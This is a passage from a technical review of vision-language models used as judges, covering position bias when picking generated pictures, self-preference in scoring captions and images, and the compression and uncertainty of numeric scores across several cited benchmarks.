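Methods that raise consistency directly have the same limit. In *Split and Merge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) cut two text answers into segments and interleaved them, so that neither answer came entirely first. This raised GPT-4's consistency to up to 98%. But they designed the method only to remove position bias, and it doesn't improve a judge that can't assess the answers.

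### *When the Judge Acts*: 300 prompts in three orders

Seo examined what happens when the judge's choice decides which picture a user receives. Seo took 300 prompts, 30 for each of ten countries, from CulturalFrames, a public dataset of culturally specific requests. Each prompt came with three or four generated pictures, which people had already rated from 0 to 1 for how well they met the request. The judge saw the prompt and the pictures, but not the ratings or the names of the generators. Seo rotated the pictures into three orders and had the judge choose once in each, always giving its most probable answer.

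The most important measure here is the gain over random choice, which is the chosen picture's rating minus the average rating of all pictures for that prompt. If three pictures have ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, choosing the best one gives a gain of 0.3. Always choosing the best-rated picture would have given an average gain of 0.199 in this test.

The main judge, Qwen3-VL-4B, gained only 0.039. It picked the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and its choice changed with the order on 60% of prompts. For a prompt about a Chilean family lunch, it picked the first picture every time, so the user would have received a picture rated 0, 0.50 or 0.83 depending only on the order.

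The labels did not cause this preference. When Seo replaced the letters A to D with arbitrary codes, the judge still picked the first picture in 52% of calls. Asking for a single choice instead of a full ranking lowered the figure only to 45%.

Voting over the three orders raised the gain to 0.065. It took three calls instead of one, which raised the median time from 3.5 to 10.6 seconds on Seo's computer. On about 19% of prompts, the judge picked a different picture in each order, so a fixed rule broke the tie. Even with voting, the judge did no better than CLIP, an older model that measures how well a picture matches a text. CLIP's gain was 0.069, and order can't affect it because it scores each picture separately.

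### Keeping only unanimous choices

A judge that follows position alone picks a different picture in each of the three rotations. Seo therefore tested a stricter filter that accepts a choice only if the judge picks the same picture in all three.

The filter kept 121 of the 300 prompts, or 40%. On these, the 4B judge gained 0.141 over random choice. On the other 179, it did 0.030 worse than random choice. A bad choice could do more harm on the kept prompts, whose best and worst pictures were 0.454 apart on average, compared with 0.404 for the rejected prompts.

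For this judge, unanimity separated good choices from bad ones. If the prompts the filter rejects get a random picture, so that every user still receives one, the gain over all 300 prompts is about 0.057. That is better than the judge's single choice but no better than voting. The filter is more useful where a developer can leave a prompt unanswered or pass it to a person.

Requiring agreement over more orders removed more prompts but did not increase the gain on those that remained. On prompts with four pictures, moving from three orders to four cut the share of prompts kept from 36.5% to 27.5%. The gain on the kept prompts was 0.139 with three orders and 0.127 with four, a difference well within the uncertainty.

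Seo also tested keeping only the prompts where two judges agreed. The second judge was SmolVLM2, a 2.2B model that did worse than random choice on its own and picked one of the first two candidates 93% of the time. The Qwen judge's gain was −0.060 on the 59 prompts where the judges agreed and 0.064 on those where they disagreed. Judges that both favor early positions can agree for reasons unrelated to the pictures, so the filter kept the prompts where the Qwen judge did worse.

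Agreement with CLIP worked much better than agreement with SmolVLM2. The 4B judge gained 0.099 on the 147 prompts where it chose the same picture as CLIP, and lost 0.018 on the rest. CLIP is more accurate than SmolVLM2 and is also unaffected by the order of the candidates, so the test doesn't show which property explains the better result.

### The same filter with a larger judge

The results changed when Seo repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger judge from the same family. It picked the first picture in 27.3% of calls, almost exactly the chance rate. With a single order, it gained 0.097 over random choice. Seo stored the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, but this does not explain the improvement, because the 4B judge behaved much as before at that precision.

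| | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First picture chosen | 48.8% | 27.3% |
| Choice changed with the order | 59.7% | 43.0% |
| Gain, all prompts | 0.039 | 0.097 |
| Prompts kept by unanimity | 40.3% | 57.0% |
| Gain on kept prompts | 0.141 | 0.118 |
| Gain on rejected prompts | −0.030 | 0.068 |

The 8B judge still changed its choice on 43% of prompts, but its choices on those prompts were much better than random. The unanimity filter therefore mostly discarded good decisions. If users received random pictures for the rejected prompts, the overall gain would fall from 0.097 to about 0.067. A developer who had tested the filter on the 4B judge and kept it after upgrading to the 8B judge would have made the results worse.

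The kept prompts alone would not have revealed this, because both judges gained more on them than on the rejected prompts. The difference between the judges appears only in the choices the filter discarded. Seo added the 8B test and the analysis of rejected prompts after seeing the main results, and both judges are small models from the same family. The contrast is still large enough to show that a filter needs retesting whenever the judge changes.

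### Which comparisons remain

Filtering also changes the mix of prompts. In Seo's test of the 4B judge, requiring unanimity left 17 of the 30 prompts for Canada but only 4 of the 30 for China. Each country supplied 10% of the original prompts, but Canada's share rose to 14% after filtering and China's fell to 3%. Any average over the remaining prompts gives Canada about four times the weight of China.

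Discarding verdicts that change with the order may remove mainly close calls. Cherep and colleagues report some evidence for this. When they evened out irrelevant differences between two photos, such as the background, the models' choices became less consistent across orders. If close pairs are discarded more often, the remaining verdicts overstate how much the candidates differ.

In Seo's data, however, the judge's inconsistency was only weakly linked to how similar the pictures' ratings were. The 4B judge changed its choice on 62.8% of the prompts whose pictures had the most similar ratings and on 53.6% of those whose ratings differed most. Discarding its inconsistent choices would therefore remove many prompts on which people saw a clear difference, including those where a better judge would have helped most.

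Filters can also remove comparisons for reasons other than position. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) describes a test in which models chose between photos that differed only in the person's face. The researchers dropped a comparison if the model's choice changed when the photos switched positions or if the model refused to answer. Refusals accounted for 87.3% of the dropped comparisons, so the models' refusals to judge certain faces affected which comparisons remained far more than position did.

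## Do judges favor outputs from their own model family?

Models that judge captions tend to rate their own captions higher than other judges do, and there are signs of a similar bias with longer written answers. Two comparisons of an OpenAI judge and a Google judge found almost no such favoritism when they rated generated images. It is harder to say how strong the preference is in any single judge, because a model that scores its own work highly may simply have done good work.

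*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. In this benchmark, GPT-4o scored descriptions of medical image quality written by 23 models, including itself. It gave the two highest scores to OpenAI models: 5.68 out of 8 to GPT-5 and 5.32 to itself. GPT-5 also came first on a companion multiple-choice test, which has fixed answers and needs no judge, so its high score looks deserved. GPT-4o came fourth on that test. It may have overrated its own descriptions, or it may be better at describing images than at answering questions about them. It did not favor every OpenAI model, since GPT-5.4 came third on the multiple-choice test but only tenth when GPT-4o scored the descriptions.

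### What two judges can reveal

In the simplest model of self-preference, a score has three parts:

score = quality of the output + leniency of the judge + self-preference.

The last part is zero unless the judge made the output or is related to the model that did. Suppose that models A and B each judge their own output and the other's. With q for quality, l for leniency and p for self-preference, the four scores are

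A judges A: q_A + l_A + p_A

B judges A: q_A + l_B

B judges B: q_B + l_B + p_B

A judges B: q_B + l_A

Both judges scored the same output from A, so subtracting B's score from A's cancels the output's quality and leaves p_A + l_A − l_B. For B's output, subtracting A's score from B's leaves p_B + l_B − l_A. Adding the two differences cancels leniency and leaves p_A + p_B. The four scores determine this sum, but not how much each judge contributes to it.

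For example, let A give itself 80 and B 60, while B gives A 70 and itself 80. The gaps are 10 and 20, and two quite different explanations fit all four scores exactly:

| | Equal leniency | B more lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A and B | 70 and 60 | 60 and 60 |
| Leniency of A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 10 |
| Self-preference of A and B | 10 and 20 | 20 and 10 |

If the judges are equally lenient, A is the less biased judge and the better generator. If B is 10 points more lenient, A is the more biased judge and the generators are equally good.

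Having both judges score a third model's output can settle the question, provided that model is related to neither judge. If B scores the output 10 points higher than A does, B is the more lenient judge and the right-hand column is correct. This works only if each judge is equally lenient with every model and neither favors the third one. The judges may also favor or penalize each other's outputs, in which case the sum measures their self-preferences minus their preferences for each other and can be negative.

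### EduIllustrate: 29.8 points to divide

In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had ten models write illustrated solutions to 230 school problems, including both the explanation and the code that draws the diagrams. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview judged the solutions on eight criteria, and its own ranked first. To check for self-preference, the researchers had GPT-5 rescore five models' solutions to 20 of the problems.

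| Generator | GPT-5's score minus Gemini's | Score from GPT-5 (out of 100) | Score from Gemini (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +20.6 | 81.8 | 61.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +9.4 | 72.8 | 63.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | +7.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −2.4 | 78.8 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview | −9.2 | 79.6 | 88.8 |

Gemini scored its own solutions 9.2 points higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 scored its own 20.6 points higher than Gemini did. Bi and colleagues treat each gap as a measure of the judge's self-preference. They cite Gemini's smaller gap, less than half of GPT-5's, as a reason to keep Gemini as the main judge.

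On the simple model, the two self-preferences add up to 29.8 points, but the 9.2 and the 20.6 belong to the separate judges only if both are equally lenient. The table contains three models from other makers that could test this assumption, and each gives a different answer:

| Model used to measure leniency | GPT-5's extra leniency | Gemini's self-preference | GPT-5's self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
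| None (equal leniency assumed) | 0 | 9.2 | 20.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | −2.4 | 6.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-35B | 7.0 | 16.2 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4 | 18.6 | 11.2 |
| Average of the three | 4.7 | 13.9 | 15.9 |

GPT-5 is a far more biased judge than Gemini when Kimi is the baseline, but the reverse is true when Claude is the baseline. Bi and colleagues call Kimi a neutral anchor because the judges differ least on it, but choosing it for that reason comes close to assuming that the judges are equally lenient.

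The three measures give different results because the judges use the scale differently. For the three unrelated models, Gemini's scores span 17.8 points and GPT-5's only 6.0. GPT-5 scores strong solutions lower than Gemini does and weak ones higher. Gemini's solutions were the strongest of the five models', and GPT-5's were the weakest by Gemini's scores, so this difference in scale widens both gaps. Part of the 29.8 points may therefore not reflect self-preference.

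A rough correction is possible because the three unrelated models fall almost exactly on a straight line that converts Gemini's scores into GPT-5's. GPT-5 scores its own solutions nearly 10 points above that line and Gemini's solutions about 2 points below it (about 5 points on Gemini's wider scale). Bi and colleagues may therefore be right that GPT-5 is the more biased of the two, but a line based on three models and 20 problems is weak evidence.

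They also point out that GPT-5 ranks itself first while Gemini ranks it last, and that Gemini's self-preference doesn't change the order at the top. But GPT-5's scores for the five models span less than 9 points, while Gemini's span almost 28. A modest self-preference is enough to change the order in GPT-5's narrower range.

### Pictures from image generators

The same arithmetic gives a very different result for generated images. Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues (2026), in *VIF-Bench*, tested generators on 1,241 tasks that combine up to seven reference images with visual instructions, such as boxes for the layout or arrows for the direction of the light. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every picture on six criteria, using a 10-point scale. Four of the generators come from the makers of the judges:

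| Generator | Maker | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Maker's own judge minus the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 | −0.11 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 | −0.10 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 | −0.15 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 | −0.33 |

All four gaps are negative. GPT-5 scored OpenAI's pictures lower than Gemini did, and Gemini scored Google's pictures lower than GPT-5 did. The average gaps of about −0.11 and −0.24 add up to −0.35 points out of 10. No single criterion shows a preference for the judge's own family either. The sum is almost exactly zero for cleanliness, which measures whether boxes and arrows remain visible in the picture, and negative for the other five criteria.

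Dividing the −0.35 between the judges has the same problem as before. GPT-5 scored the four open generators an average of 0.28 points lower than Gemini did. If that gap reflected the judges' general leniency, GPT-5 would be favoring OpenAI's pictures by about 0.2 points and Gemini would be marking Google's down by about 0.5. But the open generators scored between 3.8 and 5.0, far below the other four, and a judge that is strict with poor pictures may not be equally strict with good ones.

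Oshima and colleagues argue that the ranking is unlikely to reflect either judge's preferences, because both judges rank all eight generators in the same order. This is reasonable for preferences that differ between the judges, but a shared preference, such as one for a certain kind of lighting, would not make their rankings differ.

An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, also scored all the pictures, including those from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. Its scores were higher than the average of GPT-5 and Gemini for every generator, by 0.26 and 0.67 points for the two Qwen generators, 0.71 and 0.83 for the two other open generators, and 1.06 to 1.33 for those from OpenAI and Google. The Qwen generators gained the least, but the judge tended to raise scores more for better pictures, so the fairest comparison is between generators of similar quality. The newer Qwen generator gained 0.67 points,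 slightly less than the two other open generators, although GPT-5 and Gemini had scored those slightly lower on average, so this comparison shows no sign of family preference.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MDMR-Bench*, offer a second comparison, with newer judges and a different format. Their judge answers a checklist of yes/no questions about each picture, and the share of "yes" answers determines the score. Gemini-3-Pro is the standard judge, and the researchers repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave every generator a lower score:

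| Generators | Points lost under GPT-5.4 (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-Image-2, GPT-Image-1.5 | 2.43, 2.35 |
| Google: Nano Banana Pro, Nano Banana 2 | 3.92, 2.79 |
| Six generators from other makers | 0.59 to 4.07, average 2.36 |

Google's pictures lost on average about one point more than OpenAI's, a difference equal to the sum of the two judges' preferences. When the six unrelated generators are used to measure leniency, GPT-5.4 shows no preference for OpenAI's pictures, so Gemini-3-Pro's preference for Google's pictures accounts for the whole difference. That preference may be due to chance, since all four losses fall within the range for the unrelated generators. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that quality differences matter far more than whether the judge and the generator share a maker.

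Gemini-3-Pro wrote the checklists for both judges. If its questions happened to suit Google's generators, those generators would score higher under either judge, so comparing the judges would not reveal this preference. Five reviewers found only 1.25% of 2,962 questions to be wrong, ambiguous or unanswerable, but a valid question can still concern something that one generator does especially well.

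Google's models might also have gained an advantage from the reference images, some of which came from Nano Banana Pro. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks by replacing real reference photos with versions Nano Banana Pro generated from captions. Nano Banana Pro's score rose by 0.43 points and the score of Seedream 5.0, a rival model, rose by 0.23, so any advantage from this source is tiny.

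### Philautia-Eval: twelve models judge each other's captions

Comparing many judges at once makes it easier to see which ones score differently from the rest. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind, used 12 models both to write captions and to judge them. Its method, Philautia-Eval, is named after the Greek word for self-love.

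Each of the 12 models wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, for a total of 54,000 captions. Every model then scored all the captions from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. The researchers rescaled the resulting 1,296,000 scores to run from 0 to 1.

Averaging over the photographs gives a table with one row per generator and one column per judge. The raw averages are a poor measure of preference because the judges differ so much in leniency. DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo 0.490. Koyama and colleagues therefore standardize the table in two steps.

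The first step is to standardize each judge's column of scores by subtracting the judge's average over all generators from each score, then dividing by the judge's standard deviation. The result shows how a judge rates one generator compared with the others, regardless of how strict or lenient the judge is.

They then do the same with the rows, subtracting from each entry the average rating that all the judges gave that generator and dividing by the standard deviation of those ratings. This removes the generator's quality, at least as the 12 judges rate it. An entry of 2 now means that a judge rates the generator two standard deviations above the judges' average.

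The entry where a model judges its own captions is its self-score:

| Model | Self-score with reference captions | Self-score without |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
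| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

All 12 self-scores are positive in both settings. Each row averages zero, so if judges scored their own captions like any others, about half of the self-scores should be negative. The probability that all 12 would be positive is then about 1 in 4,096, the same as getting 12 heads in a row. The rows are not fully independent, so the true odds are somewhat different, but chance is a poor explanation.

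Individual captions suggest how the preference can work. Gemini 2.5 Pro described stacked wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most judges scored this caption below their own averages, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun, LLaVA-1.5 mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows, and each gave its own caption an above-average score.

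### What the self-scores leave open

Philautia-Eval has no human ratings of these captions, so a positive self-score means only that a model rates its own captions higher than the other judges do. The model could be right. It was wrong about the beehive caption, but the researchers picked such examples to illustrate the bias, so these examples don't show how common it is.

A model can also have a positive self-score without recognizing its own writing. A model that writes detailed captions may reward detail when it judges. If the other judges give detail less weight, its self-score will be positive even though it applies the same standard to every caption.

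The self-scores are also poor measures of how large a preference is. Dividing by the standard deviation of the judges' ratings removes the original units, so a self-score can't be converted into points. If ratings for one generator vary ten times as much between judges as ratings for another, a preference for the first has to be ten times as large to get the same self-score.

With 12 judges, an entry also cannot exceed the square root of 11, or about 3.32. It reaches this limit when the other 11 judges agree exactly and its own judge differs by any amount. InternVL2.5's self-score of about 3.0 is close to the limit, so InternVL2.5 was nearly alone in how it scored its own captions, but its scores could still be only a few points too high.

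One unusual judge can distort another model's self-score. LLaVA-1.5's entry for Qwen2.5-VL's captions was −3.25, the lowest in the table. This widened the spread of ratings for Qwen2.5-VL and made its rating of its own captions look less unusual. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's self-score rose from 0.49 to 0.934. Qwen2.5-VL therefore ranks last in the table with references largely because of LLaVA-1.5's ratings, which don't reflect Qwen2.5-VL's self-preference.

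The ranking of the models also depends on whether the judges see reference captions. Molmo has the third-highest self-score with references and the lowest without. References don't consistently reduce self-preference, even though they give every judge the same outside standard. Six models have a higher self-score with references, four have a lower one, and InternVL2.5's hardly changes. Koyama and colleagues describe GPT-4o's self-preference as relatively low, which fits its self-score of 0.55 with references, but its 1.08 without them is almost the same as the self-scores of four other models.

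The evidence that the bias is positive is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the judges by bias. To measure how many points a judge adds to its own captions, a developer would need human ratings of the same captions.

### Preferences between related models

Four of the 12 models use a language model from the Qwen family: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. In the rest of the standardized table, nine of the 12 ratings these models give one another are positive. Koyama and colleagues report that, of the 495 possible groups of four models, the Qwen group has the second-highest count of positive ratings among its members. The count is more notable because each row averages zero and the self-scores are positive, so the ratings from other models must be slightly negative on average.

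In the LLaVA family, LLaVA-1.5 favors its two successors. Without references, it rates LLaVA-NeXT at 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision at 1.30, higher than most ratings between different models. The reported preference is from the older model toward the newer ones, so the models don't all favor each other.

Other strong preferences occurred between models from different families. InternVL2.5 favored LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favored each other's captions, although they come from different companies and have no publicly known parts in common. A positive rating between two models from the same family therefore doesn't prove that their shared family is the reason.

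The standardization creates some of the apparent dislikes. A judge that inflates only the score it gives itself also raises the average of the scores it gives, so its scores for the other 11 generators look slightly low. Self-preference can therefore look like bias against other models, so Koyama and colleagues' evidence for favoritism within families is more reliable as a pattern over many ratings than for any single pair.

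### Checking judges against people

If people have scored the same outputs as the judge, subtracting their average score from the judge's removes differences in quality and leaves only the judge's leniency and preference. Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* for answers to risky requests, such as one in which the user shows a banknote and says they plan to print a million copies.

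Five models each answered 80 such requests, apart from a few that a content filter blocked for GPT-5. Two native speakers rated every answer from 1 (a severe safety violation) to 5 (safe and highly informative), and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4o and Gemini-3-Flash then judged the same answers, with access to the image and a reference answer. The table shows how far each judge's average was above or below the human one:

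| Model that wrote the answers | Gemini-3-Flash as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.90 | +0.85 |
| The four other models, average | +0.65 | +0.11 |
| The four other models, range | +0.36 to +1.08 | −0.57 to +0.71 |

GPT-4o overrated GPT-5, its successor, more than any other model, which Noe and colleagues call a clear self-enhancement effect. But the Gemini judge, which has no tie to GPT-5, overrated it even more. Something about GPT-5's answers evidently leads both judges to score them higher than people do. Both judges may give full marks to good answers in which people still find small faults. GPT-5 was one of the two best models in the human ratings, so it would gain more from this than most models.

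The evidence for family preference has to come from comparing GPT-5 with the other models. GPT-4o overrated GPT-5 by 0.74 points more than it overrated the others on average, while for the Gemini judge this difference was only 0.26. The gap between the two judges, about half a point on a five-point scale, might be family preference.

GPT-4o's treatment of short answers probably explains part of that half point. When given a detailed reference answer, it marked down answers that were safe but very short, such as a plain "no". The open models, especially LLM-JP-4-VL, gave many short answers, which lowered GPT-4o's average for the group. GPT-4o favored GPT-5 by 0.14 points over the model it overrated second most. Judging by the order in which Noe and colleagues list the models, that model was Gemini-3-Flash, which the Gemini judge overrated by 1.08. If so, the gaps are 0.37 points for the Gemini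 judge and −0.05 for GPT-4o, and the two preferences add up to about 0.3 points. Gemini-3-Flash would then be at least as likely a source of favoritism as GPT-4o, the judge that the researchers single out.

### Possible causes, and whether they apply to images

The most specific explanation for self-preference is that judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability, as earlier studies of text judges cited by Koyama and colleagues found. A language model writes by choosing words it considers probable, and those words are still probable when the same model judges the text. The explanation also covers two models built on the same language model, since they will tend to assign high probabilities to the same sentences. Koyama and colleagues propose it as the reason to expect self-preference in captions, but their analysis compares scores and doesn't test whether probability is the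 cause.

This mechanism could affect every test above in which the judged output was text. It also fits EduIllustrate, where the judged model wrote both the explanation and the code for the diagrams. It does not apply to a picture from a separate image generator, because an ordinary vision-language judge produces only text and never assigns a probability to the pictures it takes as input. This could be why the preference appears with captions and almost vanishes in VIF-Bench and MDMR-Bench, although those studies also used different judges and scoring methods.

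This separation is less clear for models that both read and produce images, such as BAGEL, one of the generators in MDMR-Bench. Nano Banana's official name is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which suggests that it is closely related to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in VIF-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Nano Banana's pictures slightly lower scores than GPT-5 did, although this pair would be a good place to find favoritism if a shared model were enough to cause it.

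Shared components could also lead a judge and a generator to make the same mistakes. A model that mistakes a pile of wood for beehives when writing a caption may do so again when checking it, and therefore judge the caption correct. Models in the same family can share the image encoder, the language model, or the connector between them. LLaVA-NeXT, for example, reuses the connector from LLaVA-1.5.

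Unlike the explanation from probability, this one could apply to pictures from a separate generator. Oshima and colleagues note that recent image generators use large multimodal language models to interpret their prompts. If such a model misreads "left of" in the prompt about the laptop and the pizza, the generator would put the pizza on the wrong side, and a judge with the same language model could misread the prompt in the same way and approve the picture. The low scores that Qwen3-VL gave to the Qwen generators are evidence against a large effect, but no one has tested it directly. Different judges can also share mistakes. In Bhatnagar's study, a VLM was more likely to approve a wrong picture if another VLM had picked it.

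Shared training data is the hardest cause to isolate. LLaVA-NeXT reused the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a larger LLaVA-NeXT model. A judge may then reward a style of description that it helped to create or that both models learned from the same examples. Koyama and colleagues suggest that common data or similar standards for good answers could explain why GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favor each other's outputs, but they can't check this because the makers of proprietary models don't disclose their training data.

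The equivalent for images would be a company that trains its judge and its generator on the same pictures or on ratings from the same people, so that both learn the same standard for a good picture. Any large effect of this kind should have shown up in the comparisons between OpenAI's and Google's judges, provided that the two companies' models learned different standards. If they had learned similar standards from similar data, each judge would favor the other company's pictures as much as its own, and the comparisons would not show the effect.

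The existing comparisons can't separate these causes, because models in the same family usually share both components and data. Separating them would require pairs of judges that differ in only one respect, such as two with the same language model but different training data, scoring the same outputs alongside human raters.

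## Why are numeric scores squeezed together and unstable?

A judge that prints a 4 has usually given some probability to 3 and 5 as well. If it always prints the most probable number, pictures of different quality can get the same score. If it samples from those probabilities, one picture can get different scores on different runs. Inaccuracy also squeezes scores together, because a judge that often mistakes bad answers for good ones gives both groups similar scores on average.

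### Four faults and what they do to a ranking

Suppose that four pictures deserve scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Fault | Scores from the judge | Effect on the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 1, 2, 3, 4 | None |
| Compression | 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0 | None, but the gaps shrink to a fifth |
| Coarse steps (the compressed scores, rounded) | 3, 4, 4, 4 | Three pictures tie |
| Changes between runs or wordings | 2, 4, 3, 5, then 3, 2, 4, 5 | Pictures swap places |

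A constant offset matters when a developer uses a fixed threshold, such as keeping every picture that scores at least 4, or mixes scores from several judges. It can also create ties at the end of the scale. If the maximum score is 5, a judge that adds a point to everything gives a 5 to pictures that deserve a 4 and to those that deserve a 5.

Compression alone doesn't change the order of scores, but it makes random error more likely to reverse it. If one picture deserves a point more than another, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge scores the worse picture higher about 8% of the time. If compression shrinks the gap to 0.3 points and the errors stay the same size, this rises to about 34%.

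### Bad answers score too high and good ones too low

The most detailed measurements come from Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B and LLaVA-Critic-7B score 5,717 answers from the 2024 benchmark *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, covering 14 kinds of task. One person had scored each answer from 1 to 5.

The judges gave exactly the human score on 32% to 34% of answers and came within one point on 70% to 76%. A judge that always gave a 4 would do about as well, with 31% exactly right and 76% within one point. The real judges' scores do carry some information that a constant 4 would not, since they correlate with the human scores at 0.30 to 0.46.

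The next table converts the average errors that Kumar and colleagues report into average scores.

| Human score | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.98 | 1.89 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 3.13 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 3.79 | 3.34 | 3.23 |
| 4 | 4.10 | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.13 |

On average, Phi-4 scores the best answers only one point higher than the worst, while people score them four points higher. Kumar and colleagues describe this pattern as compression towards the middle, but the three judges' scores are compressed in different ways. Phi-4 bunches its scores, giving about half of all answers a 4. LLaVA-Critic tends to score high, with 70% of its scores at 4 or 5, compared with 54% of human scores.

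Gemini gives more extreme scores than people do. It gave about 62% of the answers a 1 or a 5, while people did so for 34%. Its average scores for the best and worst answers still move toward the middle because it makes large mistakes. It gave 11% of the worst answers a 5 and 8% of the best a 1. Errors at the ends of a scale can go only one way, so any inaccurate judge will overrate the worst answers and underrate the best ones on average. Stretching the scores might help with a judge that bunches them, but it would not improve Gemini's scores.

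### From a score to an interval

Average errors don't tell a developer how far to trust one particular score. For that, Kumar and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns each score into an interval meant to contain the human score 90% of the time. The simplest version works like this:

1. Take a sample of answers that people have scored, and predict each human score from the judge's output.
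2. Record how far each prediction was from the human score.
3. Sort these errors and find the value that 90% of them do not exceed.
4. For a new answer, subtract this value from the prediction and add it to get the two ends of the interval.

If 90% of the errors are no larger than 1.6, a prediction of 3 becomes an interval from 1.4 to 4.6. The method works for any distribution of errors, but the new answers must come from the same population as the sample.

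The researchers prefer a version in which the interval's width varies from answer to answer. They train a small neural network on half of the answers to estimate how likely each human score is, given the log probabilities that the judge assigns to the scores 1 to 5. The "error" is now how improbable the actual human score is by the network's estimate, and the interval for a new answer covers the scores whose error stays within the 90% cutoff. The researchers test the intervals on the other half of the answers and repeat the procedure with ten random splits.

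The scale runs from 1 to 5, so an interval can be at most 4 points wide. The average widths were 3.05 points for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini. Giving every answer the interval "2 to 5", without consulting a judge, produces a width of 3 points and contains the human score 89% of the time, because people gave only 11% of the answers a 1. Knowing the judge's output therefore hardly narrows the range. When the researchers widened LLaVA-Critic's intervals to end on whole scores, 69% of them covered the entire scale.

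The 90% is also only an average. For LLaVA-Critic, the intervals before widening contained the human score for 99.7% of the answers that people gave a 3. They failed most often on the bad answers that a developer would most want to catch, containing the human score for only 53% of the answers that people gave a 1.

### Which tasks are hardest to score

The widths differ a lot between tasks. Here are eight of the 14, in order of LLaVA-Critic's width:

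| Answers about | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini | LLaVA-Critic's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The look of a picture (AesBench) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| Background knowledge (WIT) | 2.38 | 2.48 | 2.39 | 0.16 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Text in pictures (TextVQA) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 | 0.39 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
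| Mathematics (MathVista) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 | 0.38 |
| AI-generated images (DiffusionDB) | 3.41 | 3.22 | 3.38 | 0.09 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 | 0.41 |

LLaVA-Critic's intervals therefore cover between 52% and 88% of the scale. (The paper's abstract gives 40% and 70%, because it divides the widths by 5 instead of 4.) Ranking the tasks by interval width gives much the same order for every judge, so the task seems to matter more than the choice among these three. Developers can make some use of this by setting separate cutoffs for easy, medium and hard tasks, which narrowed LLaVA-Critic's whole-score intervals on the easy ones from 3.55 to 2.96.

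The main evidence for the paper's title comes from charts, where LLaVA-Critic's scores correlate best with human scores but the intervals are wide. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge can order answers well without being able to score them. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Predictions based on a correlation of 0.51 have errors about 86% as large as the spread of the human scores, so wide intervals are expected. A task on which human scores vary widely will also tend to have both a higher correlation and wider intervals. The correlations also mix answers to different questions, so they don't show whether the judge can order several answers to the same prompt.

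### The judge or the annotator?

Some of the width must come from the human scores. If one person gives an answer a 4 and another would give it a 3, even a perfect judge can't match both. In the original benchmark, people who reviewed GPT-4V's scores accepted most of them, which suggests that more than one score is often defensible.

Kumar and colleagues repeated their test on Polaris, a set of 8,726 image captions with scores averaged over at least three people. LLaVA-Critic's intervals shrank from 3.05 points to 0.68, and its exact agreement rose to 80.9%. The researchers credit the cleaner labels and the better-defined task.

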